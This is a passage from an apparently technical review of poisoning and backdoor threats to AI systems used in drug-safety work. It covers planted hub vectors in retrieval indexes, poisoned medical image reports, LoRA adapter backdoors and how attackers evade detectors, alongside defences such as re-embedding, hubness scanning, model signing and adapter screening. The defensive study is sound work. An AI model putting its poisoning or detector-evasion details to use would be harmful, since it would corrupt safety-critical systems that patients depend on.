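(1/n) Σ cos(q, dᵢ) = ‖c‖ cos(q, c)

The length of c is less than 1 unless all the stored vectors point the same way, so a query with any positive similarity to the centre is more similar to the centre than it is, on average, to the passages. If ‖c‖ is 0.7 and the query's cosine with the centre is 0.8, its average cosine with the passages is 0.56, a gap of 0.24. Li's team measured gaps of 0.23 or 0.24 for three embedding models on a large question-answering collection.

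To rank first, the planted vector must be closer to the query than every genuine passage, not just the average one. When vectors have only ten entries, a large collection nearly always contains a passage that points almost the same way as the query. With hundreds of entries, there are far more possible directions than passages, and the cosines cluster so tightly that even the best passage scores only slightly above the average. In simulations on a single cluster of random vectors, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 entries and nearly always was with 1,000. Real documents fall into topics, which makes the overall centre less likely to be the nearest neighbour, but each topic has its own centre with hardly any genuine passages near it.

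Li and colleagues planted vectors near such centres in three large collections, increasing the number of entries by 1%. With exact search, at least one planted vector appeared in the top ten results for 46% to 94% of queries, depending on the collection and the embedding model. Faster, approximate search methods were no safer. On one collection, the F1 score of a complete question-answering system fell from 51.8 to 37.0.

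The attacker did not need to know what users would ask, or even to have the company's documents. In one version of the attack, the team built the vectors from public sets of questions. This worked on ten of the fourteen collections tested, including a medical one, but had little effect on the other four, including one on COVID-19. In those four, the questions and the documents had very similar embeddings, so genuine passages were harder to outrank. The team also poisoned three public datasets that came with ready-made vectors, and planted entries then reached the top ten for more than 93% of queries. A company that downloads already embedded literature to save computing time would also import any planted entries.

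These are large effects, but a 1% addition is also large. In an index of 200,000 passages, it means 2,000 extra entries, which anyone who compared the number of entries with the list of approved documents would notice.

One type of defence transforms all the vectors so that no region attracts too many queries. Li and colleagues tried three such transformations, and none was satisfactory. One kept 86% to 90% of the correct results, but planted vectors took up more of the top ten than before. Another reduced their share to between 2% and 12%, but lost a quarter to two fifths of the correct results. The third lost about nine tenths of the correct results.

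### A poisoned index of medical images and reports

An attacker can also plant an item whose vector is correct but whose content is false. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in systems that help to read medical images. Such a system takes a new image, finds the most similar one in its index and gives the accompanying text to a model that can process both text and images.

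The team used two collections of chest X-rays with radiology reports and three collections of tissue images. They tested three embedding models (CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP) and five models that wrote the answers, including GPT-5 and the medical model LLaVA-Med. They planted 40 entries, less than 1% of each index. Each planted image had slight changes in brightness that moved its vector towards a common type of image, similar to the adversarial inputs that can fool a vial inspector. The text was plausible but distorted the finding or its severity.

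On average, performance fell by 8.78% compared with a clean index. The average drop was modest partly because the search often returned a genuine entry instead of a poisoned one. On yes-or-no questions about one X-ray collection, GPT-5 scored 61 without an index and 73 with a clean one, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. On questions where a poisoned entry came up first, it scored 50, which is lower than its score without an index.

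Filters did little to keep poisoned entries out of the search results. On one X-ray collection, a poisoned entry appeared among the first five results for 76% of queries without a filter. Six of the seven filters left that figure above 70%, including those that checked for unusual images or awkward text. Yang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the attack is robust, but the seventh filter, which removed entries whose image and text did not match, lowered the figure to 58%. Two doctoral students in medicine also struggled to spot the false texts. When asked to find 20 altered texts among 200, they averaged 0.49 out of 1 on the F1 score, which accounts for both missed texts and false alarms.

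Frequency may be a better clue. If at least one of the 40 poisoned entries reaches the top five for 76% of queries, each appears for at least 1.9% of queries on average. An average entry in the index of more than 4,000 would appear for at most 0.125%, so the poisoned ones came up at least 15 times as often. The team did not test a filter based on this.

### Molecules and proteins

Much less work exists on AI models for molecules and proteins. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, studied models that predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's atoms and bonds. They poisoned up to 10% of the training records and then added a check, which earlier experiments had often left out, that admits a record only if its text notation describes a chemically possible molecule and matches the stored structure.

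Only 5% to 26% of the poisoned records from four known attacks passed, depending on the attack and the dataset. On toxicity data, rejecting the rest cut one attack's success rate from 97% to 23%, but on data about which compounds pass from the blood into the brain, all four attacks still worked about half the time. Records that the team designed to be chemically valid all passed, and the resulting backdoors worked in 69% to 99% of cases. Ordinary accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 81.1% on the blood–brain data, although Nguyen and colleagues say it was preserved. A company with a clean model for comparison could well notice that drop.

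The closest work on proteins is *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, by Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026). They attacked a system that designs a protein from a written description, using fragments of similar proteins from an index. A single planted record, written to match the request, was among the 16 records the system consulted for 58% of standardised requests and 97% of free-text ones. When it was, the design changed in 62% of cases, and about a fifth of designs took on the planted part. The team also poisoned the training data of two protein language models, which learned to respond to a trigger but otherwise behaved much like clean models.

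Neither team tested a similarity search over known compounds, which is what assessors use SCHEMA for. It is still unknown how easily somebody could poison such a tool.

### Re-computing the stored vectors

A vector planted near the centre of a topic doesn't match the text attached to it. To find it, the company runs each approved document through the approved embedding model again and compares the new vector with the stored one. For an entry that hasn't been tampered with, the cosine similarity between the two is almost exactly 1. Differences in hardware rounding and compression in some indexes can lower it slightly, so the company needs to measure the normal range first and set the minimum acceptable similarity just below it. An entry without an approved document fails the check automatically.

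Li and colleagues agree that re-embedding a collection removes planted vectors, but they think it takes too much computation to do often. That is true for a web search company with hundreds of millions of documents. But if a graphics card can embed 100 passages a second, re-embedding an index of 200,000 takes about 33 minutes, so a drug company could do it every week.

Checking a sample takes less work but works well only against large attacks. If 1% of the entries are false, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of containing at least one. If only one entry in 200,000 is false, the same size of sample has a 0.25% chance of containing it.

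Recomputing the vectors cannot expose a poisoned embedding model, because the model produces the same vectors again. Recomputation also misses a false document whose vector is correct, like the altered X-ray reports. The company has to compare documents with approved originals to catch false ones, and records of who wrote to the index help to show how they got in.

### Counting how often each item is returned

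A passage that is retrieved for questions as different as storage, dosing and liver injury is worth checking, whatever its vector looks like. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), most of them at the network company Cisco, built a free scanner to find such passages and describe it in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. The scanner runs thousands of queries and counts how often each item appears in the results. With 10,000 queries, 20 results per query and 5,000 items, the average is 40 appearances per item. Planted items typically appear for 20% to 50% of queries, or 2,000 to 5,000 times. The scanner measures how far each item's count is from the median, because a few extreme counts would distort the mean.

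The team planted ten items in two image collections of about 5,000 items. A reviewer would have found nine of them among the ten highest scores and all ten among the top twenty, along with ten false alarms. On abstracts from PubMed, the main database of medical literature, the count separated planted from genuine items perfectly when planted items made up 2% of the collection or less. At 30%, a planted item outscored a genuine one only 69% of the time, because frequent appearances had become normal.

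The team also scanned a million ordinary web passages. None scored above 10, whereas planted items had scored 13 to 17. This suggests that false alarms would be manageable, but the planted scores came from other, much smaller collections, so a company should set its limit using scores from its own index.

The choice of queries matters most. In another test, Habler and colleagues planted ten items designed to be retrieved only for queries on one topic, alongside 15 harmless items that were often retrieved for queries on any topic. A general scan put none of the planted items among its top alerts, but a scan using queries on that topic found all ten. A drug company could therefore run a separate count for each product.

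Li and colleagues had a related problem with a simpler filter, which used stored passages as queries and removed every item that came up more than twice as often as the median. It worked very well against planted vectors built from the company's own documents, cutting their share of the top ten results on one collection from 77% to 7% while the search kept about 95% of its correct results. Against vectors built from public questions, it only cut the share on the same collection from 93% to 92%. Questions and documents occupy different regions of the embedding space, so passages used as queries rarely came near these planted vectors. Using real questions as queries should help, and a safety department has thousands of past side-effect reports it could use, but neither team reports testing this.

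### Comparing results with keyword search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no embeddings, so a poisoned embedding model or a planted vector cannot affect its results, which makes them a useful check on the assistant's search. If the assistant's search returns nothing about the liver for a report of jaundice, but keyword search ranks the current liver warning first, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

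Disagreement between embedding search and keyword search is weak evidence of tampering on its own, because companies use embeddings to find passages that keywords miss. If a patient writes "my eyes went yellow", the search should return the passage on jaundice, even though the two may share no important words. An item is more suspicious if embedding search returns it for hundreds of unrelated reports and keyword search almost never does. Habler and colleagues recommend looking for such differences but do not measure how many planted items this would catch. An attacker who can write to the index could also fill a planted passage with common medical terms, and both searches might then return it.

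## The case for signing models and tracing their origin

Several of the checks on embeddings work only if the company still has a trustworthy copy of what it approved, such as the old rows of the embedding table or the original documents. Supporters of signing want such a reference for every file the system uses. They argue that if a company lists the digest of each file, has a responsible person sign the list, and checks every file against it before loading, it will notice any unauthorised change.

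Google (2025) makes the strongest version of this case. A developer signs the model during training, and everyone who handles it later checks the signature before uploading the model to a public site, building it into an application or training it further. Google says this "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", but only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Signing models fits the rules for medicines well. Clause 10.1 of the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S puts the tested model, the system around it and the whole process under change control. The company has to document every later change, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. Clause 10.2 calls for effective measures to detect unauthorised change. A signed list of digests connects the two clauses. If the quality team signs a new list only when it closes a change request, any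 file that doesn't match the current list was changed without a request. Clause 10.1 also covers changes to the physical objects a model uses as input, such as a new type of glass vial, but the list can't detect these because physical objects have no digest.

### Digests, manifests and signatures

A digest function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. There is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second can check a 14-gigabyte base model in about 14 seconds and a 34-megabyte adapter in a fraction of a second, so a company can repeat the check at every restart.

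The signing program writes the digests into a manifest, which gives the path and digest of each file, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. With H as the digest function, the manifest is

M = {(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))}

For the triage assistant, it should cover the base model, the adapter, the settings file that holds alpha, the tokenizer, the embedding table, a snapshot of the vector index, the prompt, and the serving software's settings, including the cut-off for urgent reports.

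The person who approves the system has a private key, and everyone else can have the matching public key. The program computes a signature s from the private key and M. Anyone with the public key can check s against M, and the check succeeds only if s came from that private key and M is unchanged. Because one signature covers the whole manifest, the check also detects a changed combination of parts. For example, it fails if an approved adapter is paired with the wrong version of the base model, even if the company once approved that version for something else.

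*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for such signatures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format with companies including Google and NVIDIA. It works for models of any type and size and keeps the signature in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. A company can sign with certificates from its own IT department, with a plain key, or through Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. The tools work on files, so a company that keeps its vector index or prompt in a live database has to export a copy before signing.

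### One swapped adapter

Suppose the company approves the assistant in March and signs its manifest. In June, someone with write access to the storage replaces the adapter with another file of the same name and size. At the next restart, the loading program recomputes all the digests. The values below are invented and shortened.

| Part | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest in June |
|---|---|---|
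| Base model, including the embedding table | 41c7…e0 | 41c7…e0 |
| Adapter | 9ab2…17 | 5d08…c4 |
| Adapter settings | 70fe…3b | 70fe…3b |
| Tokenizer | c615…92 | c615…92 |
| Index snapshot | 2e8d…af | 2e8d…af |
| Prompt and serving settings | b340…68 | b340…68 |

The program does not start, and it reports which file differs. The company can restore the approved adapter from a backup and keep the new one as evidence. The company doesn't need to know what the new adapter does, which is a great advantage over testing, since a test would probably miss a rare trigger.

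If the intruder also enters the new digest in the manifest, the signature no longer matches. If the intruder then signs the edited manifest with another key, the signature is valid but comes from the wrong person, so the loading program has to check the signer's identity against a list of approvers. An adapter that the company approved last year and later withdrew because of a fault is harder to reject, because its manifest and signature are both genuine. The program must also know which manifest belongs to the latest change record. Red Hat's related advice is to specify an adapter by its digest and never by a label such as "latest", because the file behind a label can change.

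The vector index is harder to protect by signing, because somebody has to sign a new snapshot after every update. If that person signs whatever the automatic feed delivers, the valid signature also covers any planted document.

### Public logs of signatures

Anyone who steals the approver's private key can sign anything. Sigstore reduces this risk by avoiding long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an ordinary work account, and the service issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key and expires within minutes. The signing program discards the key after signing. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log, and the checking program looks for proof of that entry.

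The log's software combines the digests of the entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one digest, the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved an earlier root could detect the change. Proving that one entry among a billion is in the log takes about 30 digests (log₂(10⁹) ≈ 30), which total less than a kilobyte.

The log is most useful against insiders. An employee with the right to sign can still approve a bad adapter, but can't erase the signature from the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* claims this advantage for signing models this way. If an intruder takes over a safety physician's account and signs an adapter, the log will show a signature that has no matching change request. Somebody has to compare the log with the change requests regularly, because the loading program will accept the signed adapter.

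A drug company may not want to publish its approvers' names and release dates. Maruseac and colleagues' format also allows a private Sigstore service, but then the company's own administrators run the log. Depositing the log's root hash with an outside auditor each week would restore most of the protection a public log gives. Both kinds of log cover only signatures, so the company needs separate access records to find out who opened or used a model.

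### Bills of materials and training lineage

The signature on a downloaded model identifies its publisher but not what went into the model. For that, a company needs an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's datasets, base models and software. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal to the signing project, ralphbean suggests keeping this list beside the model's signature, together with a signed description of how the developer built the model. In a companion proposal, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean asks how to store the records that accompany a model from its original training, through the Hugging Face site, to a company's internal systems.

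Drug manufacturers already trace their raw materials, so when a supplier reports a contaminated lot, batch records show which products contain it. Training lineage would make the same kind of recall possible for models. If a company later learned that it had used a poisoned dataset of ready-made vectors, like those in Li and colleagues' experiments, it could use the bill of materials to find which indexes to withdraw. This is probably the best argument for recording origins, because the records would help even if nobody suspected the dataset when they signed the manifest.

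Few public models come with enough information to trace their origin. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. Only 7.7% had received even one "like", so many are probably of no interest to drug companies, and the models that companies use may have better records. But these declarations are tags on a web page, which are much weaker evidence than a signed record. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, a 2026 paper about Hugging Face, cites a tool called ALOHA that generates AI bills of materials for models on the site, but no tool can list a dataset that the developer never disclosed.

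The signing format doesn't yet record a model's provenance. In 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still described training-data sources, model version and hardware as information to add later. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also expects future releases of the signing software to include signed provenance, according to its paper *Signing ML Artifacts*.

### Attestation of the running model

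According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, OpenSSF's AI working group believes that signing can show whether a model running on a company's servers is exactly the model it is supposed to be. This slightly overstates what signing can show, because the check at loading covers the model's files, not the running copy in memory.

Red Hat describes how a running model can differ from the files that were checked. A widely used serving program can accept a new adapter over the network while it is running. The feature is off by default, but some companies copy the setting that enables it from a test system into production. Someone who can reach the server could then load an adapter, use it and remove it without changing any file, and the next digest check would still pass. Red Hat recommends leaving the feature off, loading approved adapters only at start-up, and restricting which machines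 can contact the server. The setting also belongs in the signed manifest.

Hardware attestation provides evidence about the machine itself. Many computers contain a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. As the computer starts, each program computes the digest of the next one before running it, and the chip combines that digest with the value already in a register:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

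Here m is the digest of the next program and ‖ joins two values end to end. Until the machine restarts, software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every program in the sequence. To check the machine, another computer sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

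If the sequence includes the loading program, the company can tell whether somebody has disabled the signature check. If it also includes the manifest, the company can see from the answer which version of the assistant the machine loaded. An adapter loaded later will not appear in the answer unless the serving software adds it to the register too.

### Adoption by late 2026

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model catalogues, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, had already integrated the signing format by July 2025. On NGC, NVIDIA marks signed models with a badge, and users can verify a download with the open-source tool. The badge is little evidence that a copy on a company's own server is still intact six months later, so the company has to check that copy again whenever it loads the model.

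Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labelled "Alpha", which a validation team would have to take into account before relying on it for regulated work. Red Hat wrote in September 2026 that the infrastructure for signing adapters existed but that using it was "the gap to close". Red Hat's own registry for tracking which adapter versions a company has approved was still a preview.

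There seem to be no published figures on how many drug companies sign their models. These companies have long experience with change control and electronic signatures, so the unfamiliar part would be preventing a server from starting when a model's digest is wrong.

### Poison under a valid signature

A signature shows who approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the file is harmless. If a company downloaded Liu and colleagues' merged medical adapter, was satisfied with its test score and signed it, the signed file would still contain the backdoor. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the signing format, asks whether signed models still need scanning. They do, because scanning looks for a different fault, although screening weights has its own limits.

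Supporters of signing reply that the company should start by signing the training data, which the OpenSSF format allows. This prevents anyone from adding examples between the data review and training, but it doesn't help if reviewers missed false examples that were already there. Careful reading is a realistic remedy for a small adapter. At a minute per example, a reviewer could read the whole training set of Liu and colleagues' maths adapter in about 14 hours, but nobody can read the hundreds of billions of tokens used to train a base model.

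Another reply is reproducible training, in which the company repeats the training with the signed data, the training program and its settings, then compares the result with the supplier's file. A contractor who declared clean data but trained on something else would then have to explain the difference. Repeating the training can be cheap for an adapter, since Red Hat trained its demonstration adapter in minutes, but it is usually too expensive for a large base model.

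The practical difficulty is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time, so two untampered training runs can produce slightly different weights and completely different digests. The company must either make both runs add in the same order on the same kind of hardware or accept an approximate match. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences might also let through a small deliberate change.

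A company that uses a model through a vendor's interface has no file to check. Even customers who pay to fine-tune such a model usually don't receive its weights. Scilife, a supplier of quality-management software, gives a related example from vial inspection, in which a routine update replaces the detection model but the screens look the same. Scilife points out that the current Annex 11 already requires change control for such an update, but a company can't assess the change if it doesn't know about it.

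Vendors could sign a statement with each release, or even with each answer, that gives the digest of the model in use. Customers still couldn't inspect the weights, but they could see when the digest changed. They would have to trust the vendor to report the digest truthfully unless hardware attestation backed the statement. In that case they would rely on the chip maker instead, and on the vendor to include filters and standing instructions in what is measured. Draft Annex 22 gives manufacturers some leverage to ask for such statements, because clause 2.2 expects manufacturers to have and review the documentation even when a supplier trained and tested the model.

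### Signatures that must hold for decades

A signature has to be reliable for only a few seconds when it is used to check a model at loading, but for much longer when it is used as evidence. EU law requires the sponsor of a clinical trial to keep the trial's master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends, and an inspector may ask in 2045 whether the model that analysed the tissue slides in 2026 was the approved one.

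News from December 2026 made this harder to take for granted. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, from NIST, the US standards institute. Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies, had said in a joint statement that the discoveries concerned some cryptography now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

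Anthropic and OpenAI don't name any algorithm and are withholding their methods, so a drug company can't tell from their statement whether its own signatures are affected. It would be wrong to assume either that the signatures are worthless or that they are safe.

If a signature algorithm failed, somebody could write a manifest for an altered model, forge the approver's signature and date it 2026. Genuine signatures from 2026 would lose their value as evidence, because nobody could tell them from forgeries by the mathematics alone. Using a better algorithm for new models would not make the old signatures reliable again.

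The company can protect those records by signing them again while the old signature is still convincing. It verifies the manifest, signs it with a newer algorithm and adds a trusted timestamp. Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* says that US agencies may have to do this with documents, contracts and code. A simpler precaution is to write the manifest's digest into the approval record and archive a copy outside the company. Comparing digests requires no signature, but the digest function must remain sound.

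Sigstore's public log also helps. Hayden-IO points out in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* that somebody who recovered a signing key would still have to enter any forged signature in the log, where others could discover it. But the log itself is also signed, so the proposal would sign its checkpoints with two algorithms, including the post-quantum standard ML-DSA.

Replacing algorithms throughout Sigstore takes more work. Most of the system long used a single fixed combination of algorithms, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026). The security company has since helped make the algorithm selectable and has written code for post-quantum ones. Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA over another standard, SLH-DSA, because its signatures are smaller. An ML-DSA signature still takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with about 70 for the usual kind, according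 to the OpenSSF Community Day slides *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026). The larger size matters to a service that stores signatures for huge numbers of small software packages, but the signature adds only 0.01% to a 34-megabyte adapter.

A drug company could therefore easily use SLH-DSA as well. Its signatures can be tens of kilobytes long, but even 50 kilobytes would be only 0.15% of the adapter's size. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the US government's migration plan, calls SLH-DSA a robust fallback because it relies on digest functions and not on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA.

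A fallback is useful because research on lattices has also produced surprises. In late November, Anthropic published new results on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. The joint statement describes these results as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that they do not break ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimates that the new attack would need vastly more computation than older ones, which are already impractical. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards, but CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. In Vought's version for signatures, the software accepts a file only if two signatures from different algorithms are both valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms.

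Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Vought's plan sets a 2031 date for switching the signatures of the most important federal systems, and also calls for new algorithms in hardware attestation, which relies on signatures too. Neither timetable binds drug companies, but a company that has to keep trial records until the 2050s has good reason to add a second, post-quantum signature now, since doing so adds little overhead.

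Equipment is harder to change than records. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA advised operators of US national security systems in December to list the public-key algorithms they use, and warned that systems bought today may keep the same cryptography for years. A vial-inspection line with a built-in signature check could easily be such a system. A manufacturer should ask before buying one whether the algorithm can be replaced, because under clause 10.1 it would have to assess a later replacement as a change and decide whether to retest the model.

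## The case for screening adapters before release

A signature protects whatever file the approver signs, so somebody has to find a poisoned adapter before the approver signs it. Two groups of researchers agree on this, but one examines the adapter's weights without running it, while the other runs the adapter on test inputs and checks its answers.

A tester can check an adapter's weights for a backdoor without knowing the trigger, because the training that planted the backdoor changed the weights. Reading the weights is also quick, and the company doesn't have to run a file it doesn't yet trust. Researchers who prefer test inputs reply that the model's answers are what matter, and that many harmless factors also change the weights, such as the task, the rank and the random numbers at the start of training.

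### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. The paper examines attention, the part of a layer that determines how much each token's processing draws on the other tokens. Attention uses four weight matrices, the query, key, value and output projections, and the adapter adds a correction BA to each.

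A correction of rank 16 is the sum of 16 simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. An ordinary task probably needs many patterns. A backdoor is often a much simpler rule, such as giving one fixed answer whenever a certain word appears, so training might store it mainly in one pattern. To look for this, the team computes five statistics for each projection. Four of them depend only on the singular values, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. The table gives these four statistics for two invented corrections of rank 4, where pᵢ is the share σᵢ/Σσ.

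| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 1, 1, 1, 1 | Singular values 5, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 1 | 5 |
| Overall size | √(Σσᵢ²) | 2 | 5.29 |
| Share of the largest | σ₁/Σσᵢ | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.39 | 1.07 |

Entropy is highest when all the patterns are equally strong, so a dominant pattern lowers it. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, uses the entries of the correction itself and is high when a few of them are far larger than the rest.

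Five statistics for each of four projections give 20 numbers. A logistic classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, using the same formula as the simplified triage model. The classifier flags the adapter as poisoned if the probability exceeds a set limit.

The team trained a separate classifier for each of three base models with two or three billion weights (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). Each classifier learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. The clean adapters covered eight datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics, question answering and coding. Half of the poisoned adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and half had an ordinary-looking phrase. Between 1% and 5% of each poisoned adapter's training examples were poisoned. The team tested each classifier on 50 new clean adapters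 and 50 new poisoned ones for its base model, and all three classified every adapter correctly.

In the Llama adapters, the planted answer was sometimes readable in the weights. The team listed the 20 tokens most favoured by the strongest pattern in one projection. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the planted answer ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the list. The classifier still caught the adapters poisoned at 1%, so it relies on more than this clue.

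Even with no false alarms, a test on 50 clean adapters is too small to rule out a false positive rate of nearly 6% with the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)^50, which is about 5% when f = 5.8%. The same calculation applies to missed poisoned adapters. Pooling the three base models gives 150 clean adapters and lowers the upper limit on the false positive rate to about 2%, but a company would use only the classifier for its own base model.

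The test adapters also closely resembled the training adapters. The poisoned ones had the same two triggers, and the clean ones came from four of the eight datasets used in training. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier recognises new adapters of familiar kinds, but not how it would handle an adapter for side-effect reports or one with an unfamiliar trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. To use the method on another base model, a company first has to assemble a labelled collection of adapters for that model.

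### A larger detector and unfamiliar backdoors

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested unfamiliar backdoors directly in *PEFTGuard*. Their detector is a neural network that takes whole corrections as input instead of summary statistics. For Llama-2-7B, the input is 64 grids of 4096 by 4096 numbers, more than a billion in all. The team built a collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters to train and test the detector. It was 98% to 100% accurate on seven base models, the largest with 13 billion weights. In one experiment, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

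These results are for a detector tested on the same kind of backdoor it was trained on. The team also trained the detector on one kind and tested it on another, using four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a certain sentence structure and a certain writing style. Accuracy was 95% in one of the twelve combinations and between 50% and 64% in the other eleven, compared with 50% for random guessing.

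Part of the trouble was that the limit was in the wrong place, which a measure called AUC (area under the curve) makes visible. To compute it, pair every poisoned adapter with every clean one and count the pairs in which the poisoned adapter has the higher score:

AUC = (pairs won by the poisoned adapter + half the ties) / (all pairs)

Suppose three clean adapters score 1, 2 and 4 and two poisoned ones score 3 and 5. There are six ways to pair a poisoned adapter with a clean one, and the poisoned adapter scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means some cutoff separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

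The detector trained only on fixed sentences had an accuracy of 64% on writing-style triggers, although its AUC was 0.97. It nearly always scored poisoned adapters higher than clean ones, but the cutoff learned from fixed sentences was wrong for writing-style triggers. That ranking doesn't help a company that has downloaded a single adapter and needs to know whether its score is too high. Training on three kinds of trigger and averaging several detectors worked much better, with an accuracy of 90% to 95% on the fourth kind.

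Sun and colleagues also simulated an attacker with a copy of the detector. Moderate changes got about 65% of the poisoned adapters past it, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 97% and the backdoor still worked 79% of the time on average. Their conclusion that evasion greatly reduces performance is true of the strongest changes they tried, but after moderate changes the backdoor is still very useful to an attacker.

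Both weight checks require the correction to be separate from the base model. If a supplier has already merged the adapter into the base model, the company can recover the correction, apart from rounding, by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones, but only if it knows exactly which base model the supplier started from.

### Running the adapter with many probes

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) makes the fullest case for test inputs. The adapter it studies labels messages to a chatbot as attacks or as harmless, and the attacker wants a trigger that changes "attack" to "harmless". An attacker might similarly want to change the triage assistant's label from "serious" to "not serious".

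The base model was a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and the clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples, each a real attack with the trigger in front and the label "harmless". With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger worked less than 2% of the time. With 15 it worked 31% of the time, with 20 it worked 73% of the time, and with 25, about 4% of the training set, it always worked. Accuracy on messages without the trigger stayed at about 95% or higher. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights was easier to poison, and the trigger worked 96% of the time with 15 poisoned examples.

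The trigger was a citation of one document in a series of technical standards. With 25 poisoned examples, citations of other documents in that series set off the backdoor 92% of the time, but similar citations of other standards bodies' documents did so only 20% of the time. A tester therefore has to come close to the trigger's wording but doesn't have to guess it exactly.

To test an adapter, Lelle put each of 21 probe phrases in front of known attacks and recorded the share r of messages that the adapter labelled as harmless. Two statistics summarise the results:

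outlier gap = (largest r) − (average r)

mean attack rate = average r

The gap between the most effective phrase's attack rate and the mean attack rate is large when one phrase works much better than the others, and the mean rises when many phrases work. For one adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase changed the label in 53% of the attacks and the average phrase in 9%, so the gap was 0.44. For a clean adapter, the gap was about 0.02.

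Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with four clean ones. When the probes included citations from the right series, both statistics separated the two groups perfectly, even if the probes did not include the trigger. When Lelle removed all of those citations, the gap still identified 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters (83%) and the mean attack rate identified 26 (87%), and neither flagged a clean one.

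All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples in their training data. With that many, the trigger worked on average between 31% and 56% of the time, so the backdoors the method missed were relatively weak. A weak backdoor can still do harm in pharmacovigilance, because it might keep one in three liver-failure reports from the physician who should see them the same day.

The absence of false alarms is very weak evidence that the screen would pass other clean adapters. Lelle set each limit at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. The main limit for the gap was 0.025, and with 60 test messages, two wrong answers after the same phrase are enough to exceed it. In a later experiment in the same study, a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 and would have failed.

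A company could test its triage assistant in the same way. It would take 60 reports of serious reactions, add a phrase to the start of each, such as a product code, a place name or standard wording from hospital software, and count how often the rating falls to "not serious". With 200 phrases, that is 12,000 runs, or a little over three hours at one run per second. The company can keep the set and run it again after release. For backdoors that respond to a subject, like the one in Kaplan's adapter, it would need whole reports about different subjects instead of short phrases.

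### Which results hold on other models

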